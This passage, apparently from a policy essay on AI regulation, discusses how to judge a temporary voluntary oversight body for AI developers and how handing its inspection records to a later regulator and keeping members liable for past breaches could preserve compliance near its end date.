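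A temporary body should count as a success if it reduces risk while it exists and makes a sound law easier to pass, and as a failure if it mainly gives legislators a reason to wait. A clear route from voluntary to compulsory rules, which Yoshua Bengio has called for, would help to distinguish the two, because the public could see whether the body was meeting its deadlines.

A fixed end date gives members less reason to follow the voluntary rules in the final months. The founding contract could address this by requiring the body to pass its inspection records to the new regulator and by keeping members liable for earlier breaches. A developer that broke the rules just before the handover would then still owe a penalty, and the new regulator would already have reason to inspect it closely.
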